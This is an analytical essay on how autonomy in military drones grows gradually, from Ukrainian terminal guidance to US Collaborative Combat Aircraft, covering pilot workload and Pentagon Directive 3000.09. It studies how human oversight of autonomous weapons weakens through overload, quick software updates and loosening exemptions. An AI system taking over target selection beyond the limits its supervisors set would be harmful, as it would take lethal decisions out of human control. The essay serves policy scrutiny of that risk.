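Ukraine is short of pilots. Mykhailo Fedorov, who became defence minister in 2026, disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week as a Russian unit hunted them, according to The Cipher Brief. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard drone developer known as Walrus said autonomy would let one operator attack several targets at once. It could also let crews work farther from the front. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less, but flying an FPV drone well by hand takes many hours of practice.

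Fedorov also argues that Ukraine must field AI drones quickly or risk defeat, because Russia is developing them too. He told The New York Times that the government was trying to encourage "every stage of autonomy". Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, believes Ukraine has to win this race by 2027.

Some of these problems can be solved while keeping a pilot in control. In March 2026, Ukraine first confirmed that remotely operated interceptors had destroyed Shaheds. The next month, Fedorov announced that the country was expanding a system for flying interceptors from hundreds of kilometres away. This protects pilots without letting a computer choose targets, but it does not reduce the number of pilots needed, and it makes the link more important.

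Many critics doubt the software is good enough. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, though he expected this to improve with time. Others fear the software will mistake friendly forces for the enemy, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns. A captain in the Khartia Brigade, the National Guard unit in which Lipa and Bober serve, compared progress to climbing the Empire State Building and said they were still on the first floor.

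Some objections would remain even if the software improved. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, regards letting a machine select targets as "a moral line that should not be crossed". Nazar Bigun, who co-founded NORDA and works on its attack software, said "I think we created the monster," but he continues the work because he thinks Ukraine's defence requires it.

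It therefore matters whether terminal guidance leads to automatic target selection. In early 2025, CSIS found that people still decided whether to attack. By the end of that year, The New York Times reported that some weapons could identify targets without human involvement at the end of a flight. One company had trained software to find a stationary target, such as an oil tank, and hit it without a pilot at the controls. People still sent the drone and chose the kind of target, but they did not necessarily choose the particular tank.

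The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, has a five-step plan that begins with terminal guidance and later adds automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and takeoff and landing. This supports the prediction that one step makes the next easier, since later functions build on earlier ones. The company planned this increase, but in Ukraine as a whole the increase looks more like drift, because CSIS found a widely shared wish to replace soldiers with machines but no written strategy and no legal definition of an autonomous weapon.

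Requiring human approval would not necessarily stop the drift toward autonomy. Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches video for Russian equipment, can identify up to 12,000 items a week, or one every 50 seconds around the clock. People must still validate the targets, but The Cipher Brief warns that tired analysts may approve recommendations they cannot properly check. It proposes limiting the number of alerts each person receives and treating an approval rate near 100 per cent as a warning sign. It would also let supervised interceptors fire without individual approval, while keeping people in charge of slower decisions with more serious consequences.

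## Uncrewed combat aircraft: from the X-47B to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Most of Ukraine's attack drones are cheap and fly only once. The United States has spent decades trying to build uncrewed jets that can fight, return and fly again. The Navy landed one, the X-47B, on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but later chose to buy an uncrewed tanker instead. The Air Force has gone further with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet meant to fight under the direction of a pilot in a crewed fighter. It has ordered two designs into production but has not made clear how many one pilot will direct.

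### Trained pilots, subject to review

In 1996 the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board studied how the service might use uncrewed aircraft in combat. The chapter on people, *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies*, recommends that trained pilots staff the control stations and be able to intervene in the mission and the flying. The study group argued that nobody can anticipate everything that may happen in flight, and that a person remains responsible for the result. It also expected automation to move some human error into preflight work instead of removing it. This later happened with the Global Hawk.

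The group advised this on the condition that the Air Force review the pilot's role as it gained experience with automated flight, so the role was provisional from the start. But the group did not want the role to shrink by default. It complained that people too often assumed that whatever could be automated should be, and it wanted the Air Force to decide function by function, using criteria such as the time available and the probability of success. For example, a person might normally decide whether to release a lethal weapon, while a computer might have authority to intercept a ballistic missile just after launch because no person could respond in time.

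The Air Force had little practice making such decisions. A 1994 audit had found that only three of 110 programmes complied with the Pentagon's rules on designing systems around their human users. The group also warned that if designers did not foresee a need to intervene, the operator could only improvise, for instance by moving a waypoint to make the aircraft turn.

### The X-47B and the tanker that followed it

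The Navy built its first serious test of an uncrewed combat aircraft around the carrier landing, one of the hardest routine tasks in aviation. Northrop Grumman's X-47B was a tailless jet with two weapons bays, but it never carried weapons. On 10 July 2013 it landed by itself on the USS George H.W. Bush, two months after its first catapult launch from the same ship.

A carrier's runway moves, so the ship sent its position and motion to the aircraft over a data link. The X-47B combined these with its own satellite position to work out a path to the deck. People were on the loop during the landing. A mission operator on the ship gave commands with a keyboard and mouse and watched the approach without steering. The landing signal officer, who judges every approach from beside the deck, could send the aircraft round again by pressing a button. Once the aircraft had stopped, a sailor took control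 and steered it around the deck with a controller worn on the arm.

The X-47B landed twice that day. On its third approach it detected a fault in one of its navigation computers, diverted to an airfield ashore and landed safely. In April 2015 it became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel automatically from a tanker in flight.

The X-47B never led to a combat aircraft. The Navy had planned a successor, but officials and members of Congress argued for years over whether it should mainly do surveillance or bomb targets in defended airspace. In early 2016 the Pentagon replaced that plan with one for an uncrewed tanker, the MQ-25, and Boeing won the contract in 2018. At the time, Navy fighters flew between a fifth and a third of their sorties to refuel other fighters, so a tanker would free them for combat missions.

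The X-47B's landings worked, but the Navy still moved to a mission with less autonomy in combat than it had planned. This counts against the prediction that each step makes the next easier. The need for fuel and the dispute over the mission mattered more than the success of the tests. Automation also advanced slowly in crewed carrier jets. The Navy first landed a jet on a carrier automatically in 1957, with a pilot on board, but its pilots still flew most of their carrier landings by hand more than half a century later.

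The X-47B is a weaker counterexample than it looks, though, because it had not demonstrated combat. It showed that a computer could handle the inner control loops and navigation near a ship, and the Navy kept those functions because the MQ-25 also has to land itself on a carrier. A tanker flies a predictable track and has no targets to choose, so the Navy put off the autonomy it had not tested.

### What the pilot orders and what the software decides

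CCA designers have had to decide how to divide the outer loop as well. At an Air & Space Forces Association conference panel, transcribed in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the Air Force's head of fighter acquisition, described two kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft safely in the air, while mission autonomy supplies the tactics a pilot would bring to the fight. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with CCAs, called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat".

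The pilot in the crewed fighter uses a tablet to send orders over a data link, and the drone reports back on what it is doing. In a test described in The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), an F-22 pilot directed an older drone that stood in for a CCA. The pilot told it to carry out tactical manoeuvres, change waypoints, fly patrols and engage simulated threats. The work divides roughly as follows:

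| Task | Pilot in the fighter | Software on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the air | No part | Controls the aircraft |
| Go somewhere | Sets or changes a waypoint | Flies there |
| Patrol an area | Orders the patrol | Chooses each turn |
| Attack | Decides on the use of a weapon and sets limits | Carries out the firing sequence within them |

The 1996 group wanted pilots to be able to intervene in the flying as well as the mission. A fighter pilot with a tablet can redirect the drone but has no stick to fly it with. If it banks too steeply or drifts toward another aircraft, the pilot can only give it a different order and hope the software carries it out. Correcting the drone this way is close to improvising by moving waypoints, which the group had warned about.

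*A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes the first time the mission software flew one of the new aircraft. Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A, which he controlled from the ground. The software had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area and choose which way to turn at the edges. It made an inappropriate turn. Because the next turn might have taken the aircraft toward another one, Search ordered a heading that the team had planned beforehand. He was supervising one aircraft doing a simple task, with an expert on call, and a pilot in combat will have none of these advantages.

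### Surprises that may be correct

Search concludes from flights like this one that operators should learn to overrule the software less readily. Crews have always treated odd behaviour by a machine as a malfunction. That is sensible with an autopilot, which follows fixed rules, and with older drones, which follow a known procedure when they lose their link. But the Air Force is buying software that can find solutions its operator would not have thought of. If a drone is patrolling a rectangle and one corner becomes unavailable, a person would follow the new boundary, while the software might cut across to cover more ground. An operator who rejected everything unfamiliar would get little from such an aircraft, and Search argues that the Air Force might then as well buy ordinary remote-controlled drones or missiles.

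He wants a manual for supervising this kind of software on any aircraft. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, since a change in the shape of a patrol area may be harder for it to handle than a change of mission. Simulators would supply the probability that the software does each task correctly, and operators would adjust that probability for live conditions. The manual would also rate a task as harder if the operator had little time to give orders.

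The proposal is better than telling pilots to trust the machine or to trust their instincts, but it doesn't remove the difficulty Bainbridge described of knowing when to overrule a computer that is supposed to decide better than its supervisor. A pilot who sees a CCA turn what looks like the wrong way has seconds to decide whether it is responding to something the pilot hasn't seen or malfunctioning. Knowing that the aircraft is, say, 98 per cent reliable would encourage the pilot to leave it alone, but wouldn't help the pilot recognise the two per cent of cases in which it is wrong.

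Software updates make the probabilities harder to use. Helfrich said the Air Force will first receive a minimum version and then keep improving it. Jensen hopes a pilot will one day be able to complain about a drone's behaviour after a flight and find a corrected version loaded the next morning. In February 2026 one CCA switched between two companies' mission software without landing. But the trust that pilots build over hundreds of flights applies to the software version that flew them. Search himself notes that software with ten thousand years of perfect training data would still fail if the latest update had a bug.

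Quick updates also change how autonomy can creep upward. The Reaper's automatic landing took years of separate development, testing and training, which gave officials many chances to ask whether they wanted it. If a CCA can take on a little more of the pilot's work overnight because a pilot asked for it, these small steps could add up to a large increase in autonomy that nobody decided on as a whole. The Air Force could easily reverse a step, at least technically, by reloading the older software. Doing so might be hard in practice once each pilot was directing more drones than the older software allowed.

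### Who fires the missile

In July 2026 a prototype of Anduril's CCA fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides to release one. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

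A person can make the decision to use weapons while a computer carries it out, as when a Ukrainian pilot marks a target and lets the drone finish the attack. How much the person decides depends on how specific the order is. A pilot could tell a CCA to fire one missile at a particular aircraft as soon as it comes within range, or to fire at any hostile aircraft that enters a certain block of sky during the next ten minutes. The second order would leave the computer to choose the target, yet officials could still describe it as a human decision to use weapons.

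The Air Force has not announced anything like the broader order. Search expects software to run the whole flight one day, from starting the engine to returning to base, but he excludes selecting targets and using weapons. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons also apply to CCAs. The example shows how the boundary could move gradually as pilots set wider limits to save themselves work, even if the statement that a person decides stayed the same.

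### Dogfights and fights at longer range

AI-flown dogfights show how well software can handle a part of combat that leaves no time for approval. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an AI program decisively beat an experienced fighter pilot in a simulator. Belfer Center (2025) says the trials and the DARPA programme that followed showed that AI could become highly integrated with military aircraft, but it still lists human trust, technical faults and ethics among the obstacles. In 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, in mock dogfights against a crewed one. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, such fights within visual range had become routine by 2026, and the next step was combat beyond visual range.

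Close-in fighting consists largely of turning and climbing to get behind the opponent, and a supervisor in another aircraft could not usefully approve each turn. Delegating these manoeuvres extends what autopilots already do, though at far higher speed and risk. By the time two aircraft are that close, there is usually little doubt about which one is the enemy.

At longer range, more of the problem lies in the outer loop. The aircraft has to identify distant objects from sensor data, choose which to attack, coordinate with other aircraft and decide when a shot is worth taking. Software that could do all this could take over the choices that now belong to the pilot. However, the argument from speed is weaker here, because a fight that begins 100 kilometres apart can leave minutes to ask a person. The fact that dogfights are too fast for human approval does not justify removing that approval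 from longer-range fights.

In tests, people have still chosen the targets. TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests Sees AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes an exercise in which a "battle manager" in one jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-flown jets, which then worked together to defeat two mock enemies with simulated weapons. The battle was small, with as many attackers as targets, and the battle manager had no other tasks.

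### From first flights to a fleet of 500

General Atomics, which makes the Predator and the Reaper, first flew its YFQ-42A in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October, according to Military Machine. The Y in both names marks a prototype. Helfrich said the time from contract to first flight was less than 18 months. SpaceWar reports that a YFQ-42A later flew for four hours under mission software while a single operator supervised it from the ground.

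Control from a crewed aircraft took longer. Crewed fighters flew alongside both prototypes in the summer of 2026 without controlling them. In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A by giving high-level orders that the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, notes that the pilot had only one drone to manage, and that the Air Force will at first pair CCAs only with the F-22.

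The Air Force has ordered both designs, the FQ-42 Vengeance and the FQ-44 Fury, and wants them to enter service around the end of the decade. It plans to have at least 500 by 2032, and *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) gives the eventual size of the fleet as 1,000. The Air Force has only about 180 F-22s, including those under repair, so 500 drones would be nearly three for every F-22 if no other aircraft could control them. It also plans to control them from the F-35 and the future F-47, which would lower the ratio if enough of those aircraft were ready.

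### How many drones for each pilot

Officials and companies have suggested very different numbers since the programme began:

| When | Who | CCAs per crewed fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Mitchell Institute, a think tank on air power | 6 or 7 |
| March 2023 | Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force | At least 2 |
| March 2023 | General Mark Kelly, head of Air Combat Command | 1 to begin with |
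| September 2024 | Kendall | More than 3 to 5 |
| January 2025 | Jim Taiclet, head of Lockheed Martin | Up to 8 |
| January 2025 | Major General Joseph Kunkel, Air Force director of force design | Classified, but "bigger than we thought" |

Kendall based the first official figure, a fleet of 1,000 drones, on two for each of 500 advanced fighters. It had little to do with what a pilot could manage. In Janes' *Aiming high* he calls the number "somewhat arbitrary" and says it gave planners something to work with. By September 2024, Janes reported, he was "talking about bigger numbers".

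Taiclet's figure of eight is a company's claim about its own fighter, the F-35. Even if the cockpit has the radios and computers to send orders to eight drones, the pilot may not be able to keep track of them all. Kunkel's judgment carries more weight because the Air Force had run tests and simulations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, he said that the service had expected to need a great deal of AI, but that simple autonomy had cut pilots' workload enough for them to use larger groups effectively. The number of drones is secret and he gave no details of the tests, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the missions were or what counted as effective.

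Later remarks by other officers are less confident. In February 2026 Jensen said that the mental burden of managing other aircraft was still "quite high". On 1 December Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on military simulation that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that Cropsey then said of CCAs that the Air Force would collect data from every sensor it could and pass the results to one person, who had to decide where to aim and what to shoot. "I think we risk drowning people in the data," he said. Trevithick adds that it remains unclear how many drones the Air Force expects one person to manage; past proposals ranged from three to eight.

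### What tests have found about workload

Flight tests have stayed well below the larger ratios of drones to pilots. Hodges's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* describes an exercise in Florida in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones in a training fight. The exercise shows that one pilot can control two drones in practice, but the published account gives no measure of how busy the pilots were or what they missed.

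Fighter pilots have supervised up to four CCAs in simulators. In an experiment covered by PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, they had to watch all four for errors, report odd behaviour and choose one to attack a ground target. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust. This is reassuring if the fault is in one drone's engine or camera, because the pilot can keep using the others. But CCAs will share much of their software, and continuing to trust the others would be a mistake if the fault were there.

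In a related Air Force simulator, pilots flew their own fighter and supervised four CCAs in missions of 60 to 90 minutes. They reported about the same workload whether the four were identical or differed in fuel and weapons. The results were preliminary and came from only seven pilots, although the researchers combined them with data from 13 in an earlier experiment. They suggest that supervising a mixed group may not be much more work than supervising an identical one. They don't show how much work supervising four CCAs adds, because no pilot flew without them.

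In the earlier simulator studies, operators with no aircraft of their own to fly managed at most four or five armed drones. A fighter pilot who is also avoiding missiles would probably manage fewer with the same automation, so eight drones per pilot requires either much better software or much less supervision of each drone.

Search gives an example that makes the problem concrete. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to send a drone an order only once every five minutes. If the pilot deals with the drones in turn and each flies at 900 kilometres an hour, they will go this long without instructions:

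| Drones | Time between orders to each | Distance flown in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 75 km |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 150 km |
| 4 | 20 minutes | 300 km |
| 8 | 40 minutes | 600 km |

An air battle can be over in less than 20 minutes. The pilot could avoid the wait by giving all eight drones one order, but their software would then have to divide the work among them. When people ask Search how many drones he can fly at once, he says one if he is landing it with a joystick and potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas. That range includes all the proposed ratios and extends far beyond them, because the limit depends on how much he has to decide.

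### How overload becomes a reason to delegate

The pilots asked for less control as they gained experience with the software. Helfrich said that when the programme first brought them in to help develop the tablet display, they wanted to see every piece of information and command every small action. After watching the software work hundreds of times in a simulator, they began to say they didn't need to see certain things. They gave up the most when their other tasks were most demanding, and eventually gave short orders that he compared to "plays" in sport. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026), a retired brigadier general's account of the same panel, also reports that pilots wanted less data as their confidence grew.

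This is some of the clearest evidence in military aviation for the prediction that each step makes the next easier. A record of success led supervisors to hand over more without being ordered to, and they had a good reason at each point. But this is an anecdote from the programme's manager, who was pleased with the result. He did not say whether anyone had tested the pilots' ability to notice an error after so many successes and with so much removed from their screens.

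According to Kunkel, simple autonomy reduced the workload, and the Air Force concluded that each pilot could control more drones. If the service uses all the freed attention to add aircraft, the pilot will be about as busy as before and will know less about each one. Jensen expects further advances in autonomy to then reduce the burden again. The worked example of fan-out followed the same cycle.

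So far this has happened only in plans and simulators. Cropsey did not blame the overload on larger ratios, and the Air Force has not publicly adopted a ratio that it would have to defend. The argument's weak point is that it treats the number of drones as fixed. Eight drones may well be too many for one person to supervise closely. If so, the Air Force must either delegate more or assign fewer drones, and officials have mostly discussed delegating more.

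### Better displays

Cropsey's own remedy is a display that makes a complicated battle simple, which he compared to a mobile phone, very complex inside but easy to use. Jensen wants a tablet so intuitive that it needs no manual. That is compatible with Search's manual, which would teach pilots when to believe the software rather than which button to press. But an organisation with an intuitive tablet could easily assume it didn't need that manual either.

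The 1996 group expected that, whatever display was used, it would remain hard to find formats that let an operator quickly take in large amounts of varied information. Thirty years of better screens have not solved the problem, partly because the amount of information has also grown. Task & Purpose's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command* raises the same worry about commanding half a dozen or more wingmen and describes one company's attempted solution. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) explores ways to help a pilot divide attention between an automated cockpit and other tasks without adding to the workload.

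Some display improvements take no control away from the pilot. A clear sign that a drone has received an order, or is low on fuel, saves the pilot from searching for that information. Other improvements move part of the judgment to the computer. If eight drones detect 40 objects and the screen shows only the three ranked most dangerous, software has filtered out the other 37. The pilot still chooses what to attack, but from a list the software has produced. In terms of the four-stage model, a simpler display can automate the analysis of information while leaving the decision with the person.

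That is probably a better trade-off than automating the decision, which seemed to harm recovery most in the simulator experiments. But a better display cannot fully replace delegation, because it is often a form of delegation itself. It also works only if pilots can find the information it leaves out. On the Vincennes, the correct altitude was available on a console the whole time.

Jensen's unit is also working on a display for use after the flight. In early tests, engineers had to search through code to find out why a drone had done something. That was no use to pilots, who question a human wingman until they find the cause of a mistake. Jensen would like to ask a large language model what the drone did and why. The explanations would come too late to help a pilot in the fight, but they could help pilots learn where the software is weak, provided they match the drone's actual reasoning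 and are not merely plausible.

### Fewer drones, or more people

Giving each pilot fewer drones is the most direct remedy. According to *ACC Boss* (Tirpak, 2023), Kelly wanted fighter pilots to learn to work with one CCA before the Air Force asked them to control two or more. This would let the service learn what pilots can do and raise the number based on evidence. The 1996 group had a similar review in mind, in which experience would come before a larger role for automation.

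Even one drone would need considerable autonomy, because no pilot can fly two jets by hand and, in Search's example, the drone would have to manage alone for five minutes at a time. Using fewer drones would give the pilot more time to check what the software was doing and would remove one of the main reasons for delegating the decisions that remain, but it would not return functions to people.

The Air Force wants CCAs because its crewed fleet has shrunk while China's has grown, and because many cheaper aircraft would give an enemy more to deal with. Limiting each fighter to one drone would work against this, since using 500 CCAs at once would require 500 crewed fighters in the air. Commanders may decide that in a large war many loosely supervised drones are worth more than a few that pilots watch closely. That would be a defensible decision about how much risk to accept, but it does not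 follow from the limits of pilots' attention.

The Air Force could also add supervisors. The second crew member in an F-15E could manage drones while the pilot flies. Search mentions controllers on tankers and on the ground, and CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* examines whether to direct CCAs from a fighter or from elsewhere. A controller on the ground doesn't have to fly an aircraft or avoid missiles, so could follow each drone more closely, but the link would be longer and easier to jam. Kunkel prefers to have a pilot nearby partly because the drone is then less likely to lose contact.

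Jensen expects that dozens of people may handle one CCA in a day, passing it from one to another. This would spread the work, and a pilot under attack could give the drones to someone less busy. It would also bring back the handovers that caused accidents with early drones. Each new supervisor would need to know the CCA's fuel and position, what the last pilot told it to do, and the limits within which it was already allowed to fire.

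## Directive 3000.09: the US rule on human judgment over weapons

The Air Force states that only a person will decide to release a CCA's weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's general rule on autonomy in weapons, does not require this. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires senior officials to approve some weapons that choose their own targets, but not others. The directive's effect on autonomy creep depends on which steps need that approval.

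### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American weapons could select targets long before the Pentagon had a policy on them. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a 1979 deep-water mine that detected submarines by sound and released a torpedo at them. By 2009 the technology had advanced enough that weapon designers asked the Pentagon what it would allow, and the Pentagon issued the directive in response. A few months earlier, the Defense Science Board had urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some of the demand for a rule therefore came from people who wanted to build more autonomy.

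The central requirement in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version of the directive defines "appropriate". The directive sets up a process by which senior leaders can approve or reject new uses of autonomy, including fully autonomous weapons. As CNAS points out, it does not require a human in the loop or on the loop. Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy* misread it as requiring that a human always be in the loop for lethal decisions.

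A commander can exercise judgment without approving each shot. For example, a commander might send an armed drone to destroy any military lorry within a kilometre of a bridge during the next hour. The commander has then judged the place, time and type of target, but no one has judged whether to attack a particular lorry.

The directive also requires displays that trained operators can understand and that give feedback on the system's status, as well as clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. These rules apply even to weapons that need no senior approval, such as Patriot, whose crews lacked much of this in 2003.

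### Which weapons count as autonomous

The categories depend on who selects the target:

| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks a particular target or a specific group | A drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has marked |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it in time to prevent unacceptable damage | Patriot in automatic mode |
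| Other autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | LOCAAS, the loitering weapon designed to search for targets by itself |

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon. In the four-stage model, the computer can take over most of the information gathering, analysis and action, provided that a person still chooses the target or group of targets. CNAS gives the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small warheads over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and each can find and attack an armoured vehicle without help. The Pentagon considers it semi-autonomous because a person chose the group of vehicles. Much of the automation added in the earlier cases, including terminal guidance in Ukraine,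 would also count as semi-autonomous.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) clarified the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons by defining a "specific target group". A particular flight of enemy aircraft qualifies, but a type of aircraft does not. A CCA acts as a semi-autonomous weapon if a pilot tells it to fire at one identified aircraft, and as an autonomous one if the pilot tells it to fire at any hostile aircraft in a block of sky, even though a human gave the order.

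### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must do so before fielding. The officials check that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the weapon, that it will stop or request instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they also check the results of realistic tests.

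The 2023 text exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

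The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of a defence law passed by the U.S. Congress, requires the secretary of defence to notify Congress of such waivers. This makes it harder to grant repeated waivers in secret, although the notices need not become public.

### The 2012 and 2023 texts compared

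Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the revision the first major update to the policy, whose drafting group he had led. A Pentagon official quoted by DoD ManTech described it as "a clarification, not a major change". Several clauses did change in ways that matter for creep:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | An uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon must not select new targets when communications fail | No separate clause, but a weapon with any autonomous mode loses the semi-autonomous exemption | Less explicit, similar effect |
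| Defence of people | Exempts static defence of crewed bases and onboard defence of crewed vehicles | Adds networked defence by weapons located elsewhere | Looser |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption | Exempt if an operator supervises | Looser |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints | Tighter |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No specific rule on when to repeat the senior review | New review if the change is substantial enough to fall outside the approval | Tighter |
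| Testing after software changes | Regression tests to check that safety features still work | "Best-available" methods, with some further tests left to the test director | Looser |
| Waiver | Three officials may request one, but it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of four officials may request one, and the exception for the legal review is gone | Looser |

The last change is smaller than it looks, because another paragraph of the 2023 text still requires legal reviews whenever the services buy or modify such weapons.

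The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is more important. In 2012 the Pentagon exempted supervised weapons from senior review if they protected people from attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one. By 2023 it had extended the exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, even if the attack is not fast or overwhelming. On a plain reading, a CCA that fired by itself at an aircraft threatening another drone could qualify, as long as its pilot could stop it. The Air Force has ruled this out, but under the directive it could reverse that decision without a senior review.

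The text here supports Singer's argument that exceptions accumulate. Officials also had a practical reason to add the new exemption, since an uncrewed ship can face the same missile attack as a crewed one. The two versions of the directive do not show whether the record of the older exempt weapons also persuaded them.

### Whether a software update can change the category

A weapon's category depends on what its owners intend it to do, so new software can change it while the hardware stays the same. The following invented updates to a semi-autonomous CCA show which would need a senior review under the 2023 text:

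| Update | Category afterwards | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| It flies a patrol more smoothly | Semi-autonomous | No |
| It ranks enemy aircraft on the pilot's screen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| It may fire at any hostile aircraft in an area | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| It may fire at aircraft attacking a drone unless the pilot stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Apparently not |
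| After senior approval of autonomous firing, it gets new software for recognising targets | Autonomous | Only if the change is substantial enough to fall outside the approval |

The rule behind the last row offers some protection against drift. The services must compare a changed weapon with the version that senior officials approved, not with the most recent one. Several small updates could therefore add up to a substantial change, even if none was substantial by itself.

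This works only if somebody keeps making the comparison. The Pentagon created a working group that can advise a service on whether a weapon needs review, but only when asked. A semi-autonomous weapon has no senior approval to compare with. The Pentagon wants officials to document why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not require a new document with each update.

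The review before formal development is also hard to apply to software updates. Formal development begins at a fixed point in a large programme, but an overnight update to a CCA may have no such point. The requirement for approval before fielding would still apply to an update that made the aircraft autonomous. Officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but quick reprogramming also makes it easy to add functions.

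The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Jeffrey Caton observed in a 2015 U.S. Army War College paper that an automated convoy lorry, though unarmed, could still injure people if it malfunctioned. Software that searches video and proposes targets could also take over much of the analysis without coming under the rule, depending on what officials count as a weapon system.

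### Reviews held or refused

Little public evidence shows how the review works in practice. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had been through the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes this finding and adds that, at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on whether any individual weapon had been through the review. No weapon is publicly known to have been refused approval either.

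There are several possible explanations. The services may have proposed only exempt weapons, or reviews may have been secret. Designers may also have kept a person in charge of selecting targets because they expected a slow review or a refusal. In that case the directive would have prevented some autonomy without leaving any record.

The Pentagon has turned down an autonomous weapon, LOCAAS, though apparently before the directive existed. The weapon could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and passed its tests. According to CNAS, it never entered service because leaders worried that it might attack the wrong thing, especially on longer searches over larger areas. A data link would have let a person intervene, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something to jam. The decision shows that success in tests does not always lead to more autonomy, and that officials could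 refuse an autonomous weapon without a special procedure.

### The position in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

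The order blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" but also calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, and holds commanders accountable for its lawful use. It does not state whether a person must approve an attack. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The annual review could limit creep if officials use it to add up the small steps, or speed it up if they use it to add exemptions.

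The update has also revived an argument about definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-enabled chain, from combining sensor data to choosing targets and deciding when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover software that proposes targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to tighten the existing categories, which people often confuse. The CSIS proposal deals better with creep where a person still selects the target, but from a computer-generated list. But it could bring so much software under review that officials would approve most of it without much thought.

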